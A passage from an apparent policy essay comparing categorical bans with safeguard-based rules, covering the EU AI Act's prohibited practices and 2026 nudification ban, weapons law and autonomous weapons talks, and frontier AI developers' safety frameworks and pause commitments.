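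| Exploiting vulnerability | Distorting behaviour in a harmful way by exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation | Services designed to help the same people |
| Social scoring | Scoring people over time on their behaviour or character, if this leads to bad treatment that is unrelated to the original context or out of proportion | Credit scores based on relevant financial data |
| Crime prediction | Predicting that someone will offend from profiling or personality traits alone | Supporting a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime |
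| Face scraping | Building facial recognition databases by untargeted collection from the internet or CCTV | Databases of photographs collected in other lawful ways |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses; most other settings |
| Biometric categorisation | Deducing race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs or sexuality from biometric data | Labelling lawfully acquired sets of biometric data |

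Germany's Federal Network Agency says the prohibited practices "inherently violate fundamental rights and Union values" (Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*), but also that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. These statements are compatible if the assessment only establishes whether a system fits the description of a prohibited practice. For instance, an employer who uses software to infer staff emotions cannot defend it by arguing that productivity rose. But some of the prohibitions themselves require weighing. The ban on social scoring depends on whether the resulting treatment is justified and proportionate, and the ban on manipulation depends on whether the likely harm is significant, so these two are categorical limits only after someone has made those judgments.

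Most of the prohibitions apply to a purpose or a setting rather than the underlying capability. Software that infers emotions from a face is illegal in a classroom, but a market researcher can use the same software on volunteers. The ban on face scraping comes closest to controlling a capability. It forbids only a method of collecting pictures, but without billions of scraped pictures a company would find it much harder to build a system that can identify any stranger from a snapshot.

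The settings in which Article 5 bans a practice do not always match the reason for the ban. The High Commissioner objected to emotion recognition because there is no solid scientific basis for the idea that software can reliably infer feelings from faces. Under the human rights test, a tool that doesn't work cannot be necessary. The UN report raises particular concern about officials using such tools to pick people for police stops or to judge whether someone under interrogation is telling the truth. Article 5 bans the tools at work and in education, where people cannot easily refuse their employers and teachers, but does not ban them in police interviews, where suspects have at least as little choice.

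Practices that fall outside the prohibitions are usually subject to other rules. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that a system covered by an exception in Article 5 may count as high-risk, in which case its provider has risk management duties. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. An intelligence service could therefore use a system that the Act forbids the police to use, subject to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

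### Why the EU added tools for sexual deepfakes

In 2026 the EU extended Article 5 to AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The immediate cause was Grok, the AI assistant on the social media platform X. Early in the year its users generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Smaller "nudification" apps and websites, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, were already common.

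Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members, and four men in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated images online. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which make the abuse easy by putting a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudification app.

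The amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 did not include a ban. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, and Parliament both added one in March 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). By April the negotiators agreed that the prohibitions should be "framed narrowly" to avoid catching harmless systems (Council of the EU, *Revised mandate for negotiations omnibus on AI*, 2026). They reached a deal on 7 May, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

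### A single-purpose app and a general-purpose model

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the new rules. They cover realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexually explicit activity without explicit consent. They also cover child sexual abuse material. The rule on adults excludes cartoons, as well as nudes that don't depict an identifiable person.

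A company may not sell or offer a system in the EU if its intended purpose is to make sexual images of people without their consent or to make child sexual abuse material. This rules out a nudification app that never asks whether the person in the photograph agreed. Adding filters and a complaints form would not make the app legal, because it is designed to produce the harmful images. An app that makes sexual images of consenting adults can stay on the market, but it should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. Consent cannot make an app for producing child sexual abuse material legal.

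The regulation applies a different test to general-purpose image models because they have other uses. The ban covers such a model only if its design or abilities make the forbidden output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. Possible measures include removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abusive users.

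The regulation therefore treats the same ability as inherently unsafe in one product and mitigable in another. A model that undresses a person in a photograph whenever a user asks, with no safeguards, is illegal. If the provider adds state-of-the-art filters that demonstrably work, the model becomes lawful, even though it may still have the ability. For general-purpose models, this makes the prohibition a safety duty backed by very large fines. The regulation's preamble says that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images.

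Michael McNamara, who led the negotiations for one of the Parliament's committees, called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in a European Parliament press release on the June vote, *AI Act*. When the deal was struck, he had told AFP that the EU had "drawn a red line" (Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026)). Both descriptions are fair for apps built for the abuse, but they overstate the law's effect on a system like Grok, which can stay on the market if its safeguards are good enough.

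The distinction is sensible. A nudification app without consent checks has almost no lawful use, so banning it does little harm. An image model that can draw the human body and edit photographs has many lawful uses, from medical illustration to trying on clothes online, and its ability to make a fake nude comes largely from combining those two skills. A law that banned the capability itself would have to ban much of what else the model can do. The drawback is that regulators must judge whether safeguards are adequate, and the answer will change whenever users find a new way around them.

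A simpler rule applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system for anything other than a purely personal, non-professional activity. They may not use any system to make the forbidden material, even a lawful system whose safeguards they have evaded. Accidental output does not break this rule. Testers also need an exception, because checking whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material means trying to make it do so. The regulation allows for one where national law recognises a defence, so a tester's legal position may differ between countries.

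### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run a copy. The developer's filters and account bans have no effect on that copy, and users can retrain it. The regulation partly accounts for this. What counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system, and the provider is responsible only for outputs that users can get without "significant technical modification".

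Somebody who retrains an open image model to make nudes of real people and offers the result to others becomes responsible for a system whose intended purpose is illegal. The original developer's responsibility is less clear. If a few hours of retraining on a home computer can remove the safeguards, a regulator could call that a significant modification because it changes the model, or an insignificant one because almost anyone can do it. On the second reading, which is stricter for the developer, it might be unlawful to publish certain weights at all, since no available safeguard would survive publication. That would be much closer to a limit on a capability than anything else in Article 5.

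Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well as gateway sites. The ban on use already covers a business that makes forbidden images with a downloaded model, but not a person who does so for personal purposes. Other law, such as criminal law, has to cover that person. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they will influence how regulators read the words "significant technical modification".

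### Laws on images in the United States and Britain

Other countries have concentrated on the images. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish a person's intimate images without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create such an image of an adult or ask someone else to. Shultz and colleagues report that Britain now has a 48-hour removal rule too, whereas EU law sets no fixed deadline.

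A British bill introduced in 2025 also targeted tools, proposing to criminalize possessing, making or supplying a program "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images. Like the EU's rule on intended purpose, this wording covers a model that somebody has tuned for abuse but not the general model it came from.

Laws about images avoid any dispute over general-purpose models, but they usually help only after a victim has found the picture. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, said that removing content afterwards is "not nearly enough" (European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). The EU's ban complements these laws. It may stop a tool before anyone uses it, but it does nothing about a picture that is already circulating, for which a removal deadline would be more useful.

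### The first days of the ban

On the day the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online. The tenth, which appeared to be offline, was governed by Estonian law. Researchers at the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation counted more than 38 million visits to the sites in October, over six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) adds that outsiders cannot verify the sites' safeguards.

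One day is too short to judge a law, but the figures suggest a limit of categorical rules. Under a ban, the regulator doesn't have to argue over whether an app's safeguards are adequate, but someone still has to find the operator and make it comply. Fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover may deter a large company much more than an anonymous website outside the EU. According to Shultz and colleagues, most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. They want duties imposed on the app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars that such sites rely on to reach customers and take their money.

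The Commission has started with such intermediaries, using its powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services. National authorities have to enforce much of the ban itself, and a week before it took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for doing so. Belgium's parliament has yet to approve the law that would give the telecommunications regulator its new duties, and The Brussels Times reports that no date has been set for the vote. These gaps affect small apps more than large chatbots, because the Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

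## Weapons that are unlawful by nature, and autonomous weapons

The EU now treats an app built to undress people in photographs differently from a general image model that somebody misuses. The law of war made a similar distinction much earlier. Some weapons are unlawful in themselves, so no army may use them against any target. Most are lawful, but a soldier can use them unlawfully, for instance by firing a rifle at a civilian.

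### The tests for a weapon

The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion from the UN's highest court, sets out the two principles for determining which weapons are unlawful in themselves. States may not use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets, or weapons that cause soldiers unnecessary suffering, meaning more harm than a legitimate military objective makes unavoidable. These rules bind every state, including those that never ratified the treaties containing them.

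The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, divides the rule on civilians into two parts in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026). Users must be able to direct the weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires. An army might drop a contagious disease precisely on a barracks, but it could not stop the disease from spreading to the nearest town.

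Both parts concern the weapon's normal or expected use. A weapon that nobody can aim is unlawful even if it would do no harm in an empty desert. Soldiers sometimes shoot civilians with rifles, but that misuse doesn't make rifles unlawful. Even with a lawful weapon, a commander may not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

The rule on indiscriminate weapons works much like the essence rule in EU law, since a weapon that fails it is unlawful however useful it would be. The rule on suffering is closer to the necessity test because it compares the injuries a weapon causes with what the army needs to achieve, so a weapon that causes terrible wounds could pass if no less harmful weapon would achieve the same aim.

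### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court first looked for a specific ban and found none. Treaties restricted where states could test or deploy nuclear weapons and who could acquire them. The court thought these treaties might foreshadow a general ban but did not amount to one. Under the treaties covering Latin America and the South Pacific, nuclear powers had promised not to use the weapons against states there, but they had reserved the right to do so in certain circumstances, and no party to those treaties had objected.

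Customary law, which arises from what states do and believe the law requires, didn't supply a ban either. No state had used nuclear weapons since 1945, and opponents took this as evidence that states considered their use illegal. Supporters of deterrence replied that no circumstances that might justify using them had arisen. A long series of General Assembly resolutions had called nuclear weapons unlawful, but many states had voted against them or abstained. Because states were deeply divided, the court declined to infer a ban.

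The court then applied the general tests for weapons. It said the use of nuclear weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with them, but it did not know enough to conclude that every use would fail them. The United Kingdom had argued that a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas or troops in a sparsely populated area might cause few civilian casualties. The court noted that no state defending such limited uses had specified the circumstances that would justify them or shown that they would not escalate.

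The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) records the court's conclusion that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful. But the court could not decide about "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", in which a state's survival would be at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote carried it. Three of the seven who voted against it did so because they considered nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances, so the tie understates support for a complete ban.

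The International Court of Justice doubted that every use of nuclear weapons would harm civilians indiscriminately, and that doubt fits the test for weapons that are unlawful by nature, unlike its reservation about self-defence. The law of war binds the victim of an attack as much as the attacker, because otherwise each side would claim to be the victim and ignore the rules. A state that is losing a war can also easily claim that its survival is at stake. The European Data Protection Supervisor's emergency exception for Pegasus was narrower, because it covered only features that would still pass the usual tests, whereas the court didn't say which uses of nuclear weapons, if any, self-defence might excuse.

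### Blinding lasers and landmines

States can ban a weapon by treaty without settling whether it was already unlawful. In 1995 they banned laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, which no army had yet fielded, and in 1997 they banned anti-personnel mines, which had been killing and maiming civilians for decades.

The laser ban, like the EU's ban on nudification apps, depends on what the product is designed to do. Armies could keep lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and damaging equipment, even though some of these lasers can also injure eyes. Armies had no stockpiles of blinding weapons to destroy and no tactics that relied on them. The ICRC considers bans most successful when they come before a weapon reaches the battlefield, and notes that full compliance with the laser ban was possible because nobody had fielded the technology.

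Early timing is probably only part of the explanation. Armies already had many ways to disable an enemy soldier, so they gave up little by agreeing not to blind him. Agreement would have been harder to reach on a weapon that generals expected to win wars with.

States tried safeguards before the mine ban. They adopted restrictions in 1980 and stricter ones in 1996, which required measures such as fencing and monitoring minefields and limiting how long mines stay active. A year later a large majority of states decided that these restrictions were not enough and banned every mine designed for a person to set off, but left anti-vehicle mines lawful.

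The 1996 restrictions had not yet taken effect when states agreed on the ban, but states had good reason to doubt them. Someone has to maintain a fence for as long as the mines behind it are live, and armies move on. A mine also explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. In risk-management terms, states didn't trust the available safeguards, so they judged mines inherently unsafe without waiting to see whether the restrictions would work.

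The ICRC reports a vast decrease in mine victims since the mine ban treaty was adopted, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. David Kaye cited the treaty as a precedent for a possible ban on spyware.

### The withdrawals from the mine treaty

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, and they argued that after its invasion of Ukraine they needed every available means of slowing an attack by a neighbour the treaty does not bind. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its own obligations, though the treaty has no provision for this and does not let a state leave during a war.

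The governments had changed their view of the military value of mines, which were no better than before at sparing civilians. If a weapon is unlawful by nature, its military value is irrelevant, so these governments evidently saw the ban as a bargain worth keeping only while the threat was low. The treaty let them treat it that way, because a state at peace can withdraw on six months' notice.

The five countries are still bound by the 1996 restrictions, so they have moved from a categorical limit back to the kind of safeguards that most states once found inadequate. They say they will use mines responsibly. No state can withdraw from the customary rule against indiscriminate weapons as it can from a treaty, but states disagree about whether anti-personnel mines are indiscriminate under that rule.

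The mine treaty is far from collapse, with about 160 countries still in it, but the departures suggest that a ban is fragile where a state wants the weapon and its most dangerous rival has not given it up. The laser ban has lasted three decades, but no government has yet faced comparable pressure to abandon it.

### General Comment 36

In *General comment No. 36*, its interpretation of the right to life adopted in October 2018, the UN Human Rights Committee took a firmer line on nuclear weapons than the International Court of Justice had. The Committee consists of independent experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on rights such as free speech, fair trials and life.

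Paragraph 66 says that the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction, in particular nuclear weapons, is incompatible with respect for the right to life, because the weapons are indiscriminate in effect and of a nature to destroy human life on a catastrophic scale. It makes no exception for self-defence. The limit covers having the capability as well as using it. States must refrain from developing or acquiring such weapons, and according to the Arms Control Association's *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD*, the Committee also wants them to destroy existing stockpiles and provide reparations to victims of nuclear use and testing.

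The Committee doesn't explain how it dealt with the court's doubts about strikes far from civilians and about a state's survival. The Covenant forbids taking life "arbitrarily", and the court said in the same 1996 opinion that in wartime the law of war determines what is arbitrary. On that view, a human rights body can't use the right to life to fill a gap in the law of war.

One answer is the scale of the possible harm. A state that fires a small nuclear weapon at a ship is relying on its enemy not to respond with larger ones. If it is wrong, many people will die, including people in countries outside the war, and nobody can undo the mistake. This is a strong reason to prohibit even the uses that look harmless in isolation. But the argument depends on the risk of escalation, and those who believe in deterrence predict the opposite, that threatening to use nuclear weapons prevents wars.

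General comments carry weight with courts and other UN bodies but do not bind states. The Arms Control Association reports that several nuclear-armed states objected while the Committee was considering the text, saying that weapons of mass destruction were outside the Covenant's scope. The Committee had also discussed nuclear weapons in 1984, in language that the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy calls less emphatic.

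Paragraph 65 treats autonomous weapons more conditionally. The Committee says that weapon systems lacking human compassion and judgment raise difficult questions about the right to life, including who is legally responsible for their use. It says States should not develop or operate them unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law. The burden of proof is the same as in the High Commissioner's moratorium on live facial recognition, but here it applies before the technology exists. However, the Committee doesn't specify in this paragraph who must accept the proof, so a government could assess its own weapons in secret and declare that they comply.

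### What the Red Cross would ban

The ICRC uses the term "autonomous weapon" for a weapon that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a *target profile*, such as the shape and heat of a tank. The user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Many warships carry systems that shoot down incoming missiles this way, and mines are a crude example of the same principle.

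In May 2021, the ICRC (2021) called for binding rules that would ban some of these weapons and restrict the others:

- States would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
- They would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people.
- They would restrict all others through limits on the targets, on how long and over what area the weapon operates, and on its use near civilians. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to deactivate it in time.

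The ban on unpredictable weapons largely applies the existing rule against indiscriminate ones. If users cannot foresee what will trigger a strike, they cannot aim the weapon, and the ICRC compares using it to blind firing. It considers weapons that use machine learning likely to be unpredictable in this way, and is most concerned about those that keep changing after activation.

That judgment is convincing for a weapon that learns in the field, because it may attack things that nobody tested it on. It is less convincing for a weapon whose software stays fixed after testing. Testers can measure how often such a weapon mistakes a tractor for a tank, even if they can't explain each mistake. Gunners also know only roughly where a shell will land, but a stray shell usually lands fairly near its target, whereas an autonomous weapon may hit the tractor anywhere in the area it searches. A fixed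 system might therefore be predictable enough over a small patch of sea but far too unpredictable over a city. Better testing could also move a weapon out of the banned category, so this ban depends on the safeguards that exist.

The first argument against autonomous weapons that target people is that a person's status as a lawful target can change after the weapon is activated. In the ICRC's view, a commander activating a weapon has to be sure that every possible strike will be lawful for as long as the weapon operates. A tank will probably still be a military target an hour later, but a soldier may be wounded or surrender within seconds, after which nobody may attack him. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and even a person standing nearby can find it hard to judge whether they are doing so. The ICRC writes in its *Working paper submitted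 to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that it is difficult to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. It also warns that police and armed groups could acquire them.

For similar reasons, the ICRC would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. A bus, by contrast, is a lawful target while it carries soldiers but not after civilians replace them, even though it looks the same.

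The ICRC objects on ethical grounds to having an algorithm determine who lives and dies, however well the weapon works. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that this is "not something that you can fix with better technology" (NPR's *Killer robots* (2026)). Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* similarly argues that autonomous weapons cannot value human life in the way respect for dignity requires.

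An artillery shell can't value human life either. Supporters of a ban can answer that a person decided to fire the shell at a particular target. But a person also decides to activate an autonomous weapon, usually knowing what kind of target it will attack and where. The moral difference seems to grow with the time and distance between that decision and the killing, so it's hard to say where to draw an absolute line. The legal argument about surrender is easier to defend, though better sensors could weaken it.

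### Whether existing law is enough

Russia has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and the United States prefers non-binding guidelines. They argue that a weapon nobody can direct at a military target is already unlawful, so a treaty banning it again would add little. In 2023 a group of government experts agreed at the UN that states must not deploy autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023)). Countries that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also review the legality of every new weapon they develop or buy, and a careful reviewer should reject any weapon that cannot comply.

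The ICRC accepts that rigorous reviews should already prevent the worst autonomous weapons, but objects that states disagree about what the existing rules require. Reviewers in two countries could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. A weapon that uses machine learning may also need a new review whenever its behaviour changes. A draft UN text, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), asks states to review significant modifications, but it makes sharing their review practices voluntary and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Outsiders would then have as little chance of checking a review as they had of checking Hungary's inquiry into Pegasus.

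Supporters of autonomous weapons also say the weapons could make attacks more precise, with fewer violations of the law, than attacks carried out by people. The weapons can react faster, and they keep working when an enemy jams the radio link that a remotely controlled drone needs. The ICRC replies that the comparison should be between people who choose specific targets and people who use weapons that don't let them choose. In its view, the lack of choice makes attacks less precise.

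The ICRC is right to compare the ways people use weapons, but the result of that comparison depends on what the army would use instead. A weapon that homes in on radar signals may kill fewer civilians than an artillery barrage on the hill where the army thinks the radar is. Against people, the alternative is often a remotely controlled drone whose operator can see someone raise his hands. The argument from precision is therefore fairly strong for attacks on equipment but weak for attacks on people, except where jamming rules out remote control. This supports the ICRC's proposal to treat the two kinds of attack differently.

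Enforcement is a more serious problem for a ban. The ICRC notes that many remotely controlled weapons can already identify and track targets by themselves, and that a software upgrade or a change of military doctrine could let them fire without an operator. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse but can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software requires a human command to fire. Spyware with restricted functions is hard to verify for the same reason if the operator can turn those functions back on. A ban could still affect what companies openly sell and how armies train, but governments that suspect their rivals of cheating would want to keep the option, as the countries leaving the mine treaty did.

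### The UN talks in late 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which they added the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The chair of an expert group told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026). The July draft prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires, which existing law already comes close to forbidding. It also called for human judgement and control, and for testing in realistic conditions. It did not ban weapons that target people, the change that would have altered the law most, and the drafters had removed an earlier restriction to targets that are military by nature. The ICRC asked for both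 the ban and the restriction to be included but considered the text a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

In 2025, 156 states backed a General Assembly resolution calling for continued work on the experts' text with a view to future negotiation. Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international campaign, promoted the resolution. By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

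The parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

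On 21 November, negotiators announced a compromise under which the parties will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons and a group of experts will report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the compromise a significant achievement but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short. The UN Secretary-General had wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin this year.

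The delay matters because autonomous weapons are moving from the position of blinding lasers, which were banned in 1995 before they came into wide use, towards that of anti-personnel mines, which were already in wide use when a treaty banned them in 1997. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people other than mines. Activists now say that armies in a few conflicts have deployed drones that can strike independently, though not yet widely. The US military set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. The more armies rely on these weapons, the more they will have to give up under a ban.

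States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the Convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Supporters of the mine ban did this in 1997, after the consensus talks had produced only restrictions. They quickly got a strong treaty, but the largest military powers did not join, and Russia's neighbours later left because Russia was not bound by it. Autonomous weapons may be even harder to give up while those powers stay out, because a country that renounced them could find that its drones stop fighting when they lose their radio links while an opponent's continue.

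## AI risk management frameworks and their provisions for stopping

No treaty limits the abilities of general-purpose AI models, so the decision to stop building one is mostly up to its developer. The large developers have written rules for that decision in their frontier safety frameworks, and governments have added guidance and some laws. Critics object that all of these rules assume any capability can be mitigated with the right safeguards.

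Every framework discussed here provides for holding a model back when safeguards fall short, but each treats the stop as temporary, and none names a capability that nobody may ever build. METR, the evaluator that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, describes them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as ways to keep risk at an acceptable level. This assumes that developers can reach such a level.

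### NIST and the EU code of practice

NIST says that work on an AI system with unacceptable risk should stop until the risk is manageable. It gives three examples of unacceptable risk: significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or catastrophic risks are present. Read literally, this means a developer should stop because of a catastrophic danger even if nobody has been harmed yet.

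The rule is weaker in practice because each organisation sets its own risk tolerance and can rely on its own evidence. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, now under revision, is also voluntary. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where nobody has settled how much AI risk to tolerate. Advanced AI is arguably such a case, and the concession leaves open whether a developer should then wait or go ahead.

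The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is much more specific. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. A developer that signs must define measurable risk tiers in advance, based largely on what a model can do, and explain which tiers it would accept and with what safety margin. It must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

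If the developer cannot conclude that the risks are acceptable, it may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until they are. Depending on the case, it must keep the model off the market, restrict it or recall it, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The developer still makes the first judgment, using criteria it wrote itself, although the code generally calls for outside evaluators too. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks also binds developers that don't sign. Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine one that refuses. A model that fails the assessment can still return with better safeguards. The Act rules out that remedy only for the practices banned in Article 5.

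### Anthropic's move away from a promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels.

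Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are strict, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One is that once AI can greatly accelerate AI research, a developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models would not make any group, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

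Its reason is that if one developer pauses while its competitors continue with weak safeguards, the least careful will set the pace and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. The countries that left the mine treaty reasoned similarly about a neighbour the treaty did not bind. The argument has force, but every leading developer can make it about the others, and none of them will stop if they all act on it.

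Anthropic now promises a delay in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. Both also involve what it calls *highly capable* models, meaning those past its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will hold back until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
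- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will hold back until its own protection is at least as good.

In the first situation, a delay can end because a rival has caught up, even if the model is no safer. In all other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" but does not promise to.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, make the final decision on the basis of a risk report. The report must explain whether the benefits of going ahead justify the remaining risk, so any danger can be weighed against benefits, unlike the essence of a right, which is exempt from weighing. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. Outside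 experts must review reports on highly capable models if the public version leaves out important information. They can publish their disagreement, but the policy gives them no veto.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones (Zinner 2026, in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to reach double its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. The company's plan for this stage includes ambitious security projects, detailed logging of AI development, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but no automatic stop.

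Anthropic then chose to slow down anyway. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. The company said that no security incident had forced the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

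So a company can stop even if no rule forces it to, but it can also resume whenever it likes. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains the thinking behind the delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers a halt to all AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes safe AI is possible. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He therefore accepts that advanced AI could turn out to be inherently unsafe, though this promise doesn't specify what evidence would persuade him.

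### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also started with a firmer rule, saying it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). The company revised its framework in April 2025.

Under OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area can be released only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability needs such safeguards during development too, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified the safeguards required at that level. OpenAI can relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it has to say so publicly.

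In August 2026, OpenAI found early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. The company had recently had a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* tied the pace of development to stronger monitoring, alignment and security. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead and that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework.

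On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the stronger safeguards the company then required. OpenAI thus responded to the framework's top danger level by adding protection rather than giving up the capability. A rule that halts work until a company specifies a safeguard standard is also fairly easy to satisfy if the company writes the standard itself.

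Google DeepMind comes closest to making the assumption that critics complain about. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks. The company prepares plans in advance to "ensure severe risks are mitigated" when a model reaches one of these levels, according to its website. That goal leaves little room for the possibility that mitigation fails at some level.

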